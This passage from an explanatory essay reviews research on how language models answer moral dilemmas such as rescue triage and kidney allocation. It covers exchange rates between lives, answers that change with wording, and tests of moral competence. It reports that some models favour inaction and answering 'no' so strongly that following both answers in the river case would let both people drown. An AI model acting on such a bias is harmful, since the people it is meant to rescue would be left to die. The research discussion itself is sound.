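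The researchers read about 100 responses and listed 16 kinds of reason, classing eight as consequentialist and eight as deontological. The consequentialist reasons included saving the most lives, saving the most years of life and saving people with dependants, while the deontological ones included treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable and obeying the law. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the reasons in every response. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, it found about 86% of the reasons they had found, and about 85% of its labels were correct.

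The table shows the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, averaged over all models. Scores range from −1, if every reason was deontological, to 1, if every reason was consequentialist.

| When the model gave its reasons | All dilemmas | Age | Gender | Social status | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| After choosing | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

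Samway and colleagues describe models' reasoning before a choice as mainly deontological, but the average was almost even, with about 53% of reasons consequentialist. In explanations given after the choice, the figure rose to about 62%. The topic affected this share more than whether the reasoning came before or after the choice. Models cited consequences most when the victims differed in age, perhaps because people often discuss age in terms of the years someone has left.

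Reasoning before choosing led models to save the larger group more often while citing consequences less. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. These results are compatible because a deontological reason can lead to the choice a consequentialist would make. For example, models that often appealed to human equality also tended to save the larger group. If every life counts equally, five lives can seem to count for more than one, though Taurek would object to this common inference.

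The labels are open to dispute. A model's reasoning is labelled deontological if it saves a girl because children are vulnerable, and consequentialist if it saves her because of the years she would live. But a rule consequentialist could also give the first reason, if a rule of protecting children had the best results. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that their consequentialist category leaves out rule utilitarianism.

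They also compared six "reasoning models", which developers train to deliberate before answering, with similar ordinary models. Five of the six gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, and all six saved the larger group more often. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only six pairs and the models in a pair could differ in other ways.

The written reasons may not have produced the choices. Across models, reasons given before a choice predicted it better than reasons given afterwards, which is some evidence that the earlier reasoning influences the choice. But Samway and colleagues cite experiments in which models' answers didn't consistently depend on their written steps.

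### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers can instead ignore the reasons and look for a pattern in many choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which "state of the world" they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the options reversed, then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices.

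Each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², because a model doesn't always give the same answer. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the size of the gap into a probability. If *x* scores 1 point higher on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The scores fitted large models better than small ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

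Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where U is the utility of *N* lives. Comparing two countries' curves gives an exchange rate between their lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that the curve is ln(*N*) + 2.3 for country J and ln(*N*) for country K. One life in J then has a utility of 2.3, the same as about ten lives in K, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3. From curves like these, the researchers concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question might be that it has no such preference.

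That conclusion goes well beyond the choices GPT-4o made. GPT-4o was asked which state of the world it would prefer, and a model could answer as if comparing two pieces of news it had no power to affect. The curve is also a peculiar measure of lives. It rises as much from one survivor to two as from 1,000 to 2,000, and it has no score for zero survivors, the most likely result of either rescue at the river.

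*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the forced choice had created the ranking of countries. It used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same 11 countries, but let the model rate its preference on a scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again rated some countries above others. When the scale had a fifth, neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. The paper concludes that such answers result largely from how the question is asked.

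The criticism is right about the headline figure, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial. If the model were breaking ties at random, the forced choices should not have produced a ranking of countries, so something other than chance seems to have influenced the model when it couldn't stay neutral. A rescue robot that can reach only one person can't stay neutral either, and if it always broke ties against the same nationality, it would do real harm even if it reported no preference.

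### Answers that change with the wording

A model's choices reveal a moral standard only if they stay the same when morally irrelevant details change. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study that had given language models Moral Machine dilemmas. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a small Llama 2 model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, whatever the options contained. Almost all of its apparent preferences about age, sex and numbers reversed.

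The invalid answers included statements that the model could not choose because people would die either way. Oh and Demberg thought this a good response in principle but had to discard it from their analysis. When a model refused or used the wrong format, Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times in all. Studies that require a choice can therefore make models look more willing to choose than they are.

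Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. But Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a related bias in later models, which favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than human participants did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The biases probably came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, because versions without that training didn't show them in the same way.

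A bias of this kind could be fatal at the river. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether the robot should leave the girl to save Spooner, and "no" again when asked whether it should leave Spooner to save the girl. Each answer sounds humane, but a robot that followed both would let Spooner and the girl drown.

### Who gets the kidney

Newer models can give stable answers that differ from most people's. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families. They ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the main story, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, used drugs or smoked, and has since stopped. The model can give the kidney to either patient or decide at random.

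In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B, and the remaining 29% or so allocated it at random. Models with extended reasoning chose Patient A only 9.4% of the time, and those without it did so 24.7% of the time. Both groups of models allocated the kidney at random in nearly all their other answers. Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini chose Patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

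The models considered Patient B at least partly to blame. In a related set of stories, they rated such patients' responsibility for their behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as the human average of 4.42. But they considered allocating the kidney on that basis much more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Most models that held the patient responsible but still chose at random acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

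Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the wording explained the preference for chance. They replaced "decide randomly" with phrases such as "flip a coin", and they also asked about the kidney without the questions about responsibility. The preference remained. An earlier study of a similar problem had found that models rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their own patients being identical apart from past behaviour.

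That condition limits what the result implies for the river accident. Both patients would benefit equally from the kidney, so choosing between them at random causes no extra deaths. Choosing at random between Spooner and the girl would cause 170 more deaths per 1,000 accidents than always saving Spooner. Perhaps the models choose at random only when two people don't differ in any way the models treat as relevant, and they might well treat Spooner's better odds as relevant.

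A third set of stories weakly supports this reading. In these, the scarce treatment was a hip replacement, and smoking hadn't caused the illness but made recovery from surgery harder. The models chose the non-smoker in 23% of hip cases, against 16% of kidney cases and 12% of lung cancer cases, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. Most of the increase came from a few models. One version of Claude Haiku allocated at random in every kidney and lung case but chose the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases.

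Whether Patient B had known about the risk also affected the models' choices more than people's. Without extended reasoning, the models gave Patient A the kidney 37.4% of the time if B had understood the risk, but only 12.6% if B could not have known about it, while people's answers hardly changed. Someone who thinks blame requires knowledge would call the models more consistent than the people here.

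*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found a similar preference for equality in 11 models. When principles of medical ethics conflicted in decisions about rare diseases, every model favoured justice over the alternatives, including benefit to the patient. Justice can mean giving most to those in greatest need, but the models usually took it to mean equal distribution. This interpretation could disadvantage a small group of very sick patients, whom a need-based rule would put first.

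### Marking an answer about the river

Whether the models did well in the kidney study depends on the standard used to judge them. They fail if the right answer is the one the majority gave. If only the expected number of lives matters, all the options are equally good, so no choice counts as wrong. The models pass if the rule is that past behaviour must not affect treatment.

The river case shows further differences between the tests. The table shows the results for four invented answers, assuming that most people in the town want children saved first and that the rule in force forbids valuing lives differently by age.

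| Answer | Majority opinion | Most expected lives | Rule against valuing lives by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save Spooner, because he is likelier to survive | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Save Spooner, because adults contribute more to society | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Save the girl, because children come first | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Toss a coin, because both lives matter equally | Fails | Fails | Passes |

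The first two answers both lead to the man's rescue, so a test that recorded only the choice would score them equally. But if the girl had the better odds, a model that reasoned in the first way would save her, while one that reasoned in the second way would still save the man.

Consistency needs a separate test, because one answer can't show it. An examiner could list the girl first, or give the chances of dying (55% and 89%) instead of the chances of surviving, and the model's choice should stay the same. This test catches models that respond to option labels, but a model that always saved the taller person would pass it. *Utility Engineering* averages over the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would appear in its data to have no preference between the two people.

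Critics of existing tests want examiners to look more closely at models' reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that current evaluations focus on whether a model's verdicts match human judgements and may therefore miss abilities it needs in real use. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes a similar criticism and cites a 2022 study in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording the questions without changing their moral content.

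*MoReBench* (2025) tries to assess the reasoning directly. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios, for which experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what a good response should include or avoid. The criteria include identifying the relevant considerations and weighing the trade-offs between them. At the river, a response might earn credit for comparing the odds, mentioning Spooner's shout and admitting that the person left behind loses a chance to live. A response in favour of saving the girl could score as well as one in favour of saving Spooner. That is reasonable where thoughtful people disagree, but a hospital or rescue service would still have to decide which choice it wanted the system to make.

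A high mark for reasoning also doesn't show that the reasoning guided the choice. In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, many of them at Google DeepMind, published a proposal in *Nature* for testing moral competence, which they define as giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. A model may perform well without this competence by imitating the moral reasoning in the human writing it was trained on. Competence is also hard to test because moral decisions depend on many details of context and a model used around the world will meet people with different moral views.

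Haas and colleagues recommend both tests that look for positive evidence of competence and adversarial tests, which try to expose a model that is only imitating. In the river example, an examiner could raise the girl's chance of survival from 11% to 60% and see whether the answer changes, then restore it and change only the colour of her car. A model that responds to the first change but not the second is at least using the odds. Someone would still have to decide which details should matter, and the girl's age is the obvious difficulty. A consequentialist who counts years of life wants the model to consider her age, while the rule in the table forbids the model to value her life differently because of it.

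The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives organ allocation as an example of a task that would require evidence of competence first. The British liver score has no moral competence, but its designers chose its objective openly and anyone can check what goes into it. A hospital that replaced the score with a language model would need evidence of competence because it would be giving up a formula that anyone can check.

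### From written answers to deployed systems

Answers to written dilemmas are weak evidence of what a deployed system would do. Even two written tests can disagree, and controlling a machine differs from a written test much more than two such tests differ from each other. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced their A-or-B questions with open ones, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome that scored highest in their earlier answers only a little more than 60% of the time.

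The dilemmas also supply most of the facts that a real system would have to find out. The prompts in the kidney study stated that two patients were alike in every other respect, and the model answered as if it were a survey participant. A hospital's model would work from incomplete records, under the hospital's instructions, and a doctor might make the final decision. Any of these differences could change the result. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, when a model agreed that a patient was responsible for an illness, its recommendation usually didn't follow from that judgment. They worry that a doctor who saw the judgment would expect the recommendation to follow from it.

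A rescue robot built around a language model would also need other software to recognise people, estimate their chances and move the machine. If the vision software missed the girl, the model would never face the dilemma, however well it had answered in written tests. The robot's makers could learn more by running the whole system through thousands of simulated accidents, with murky camera images and wrong estimates, and recording whom it went to. They would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model or its instructions.
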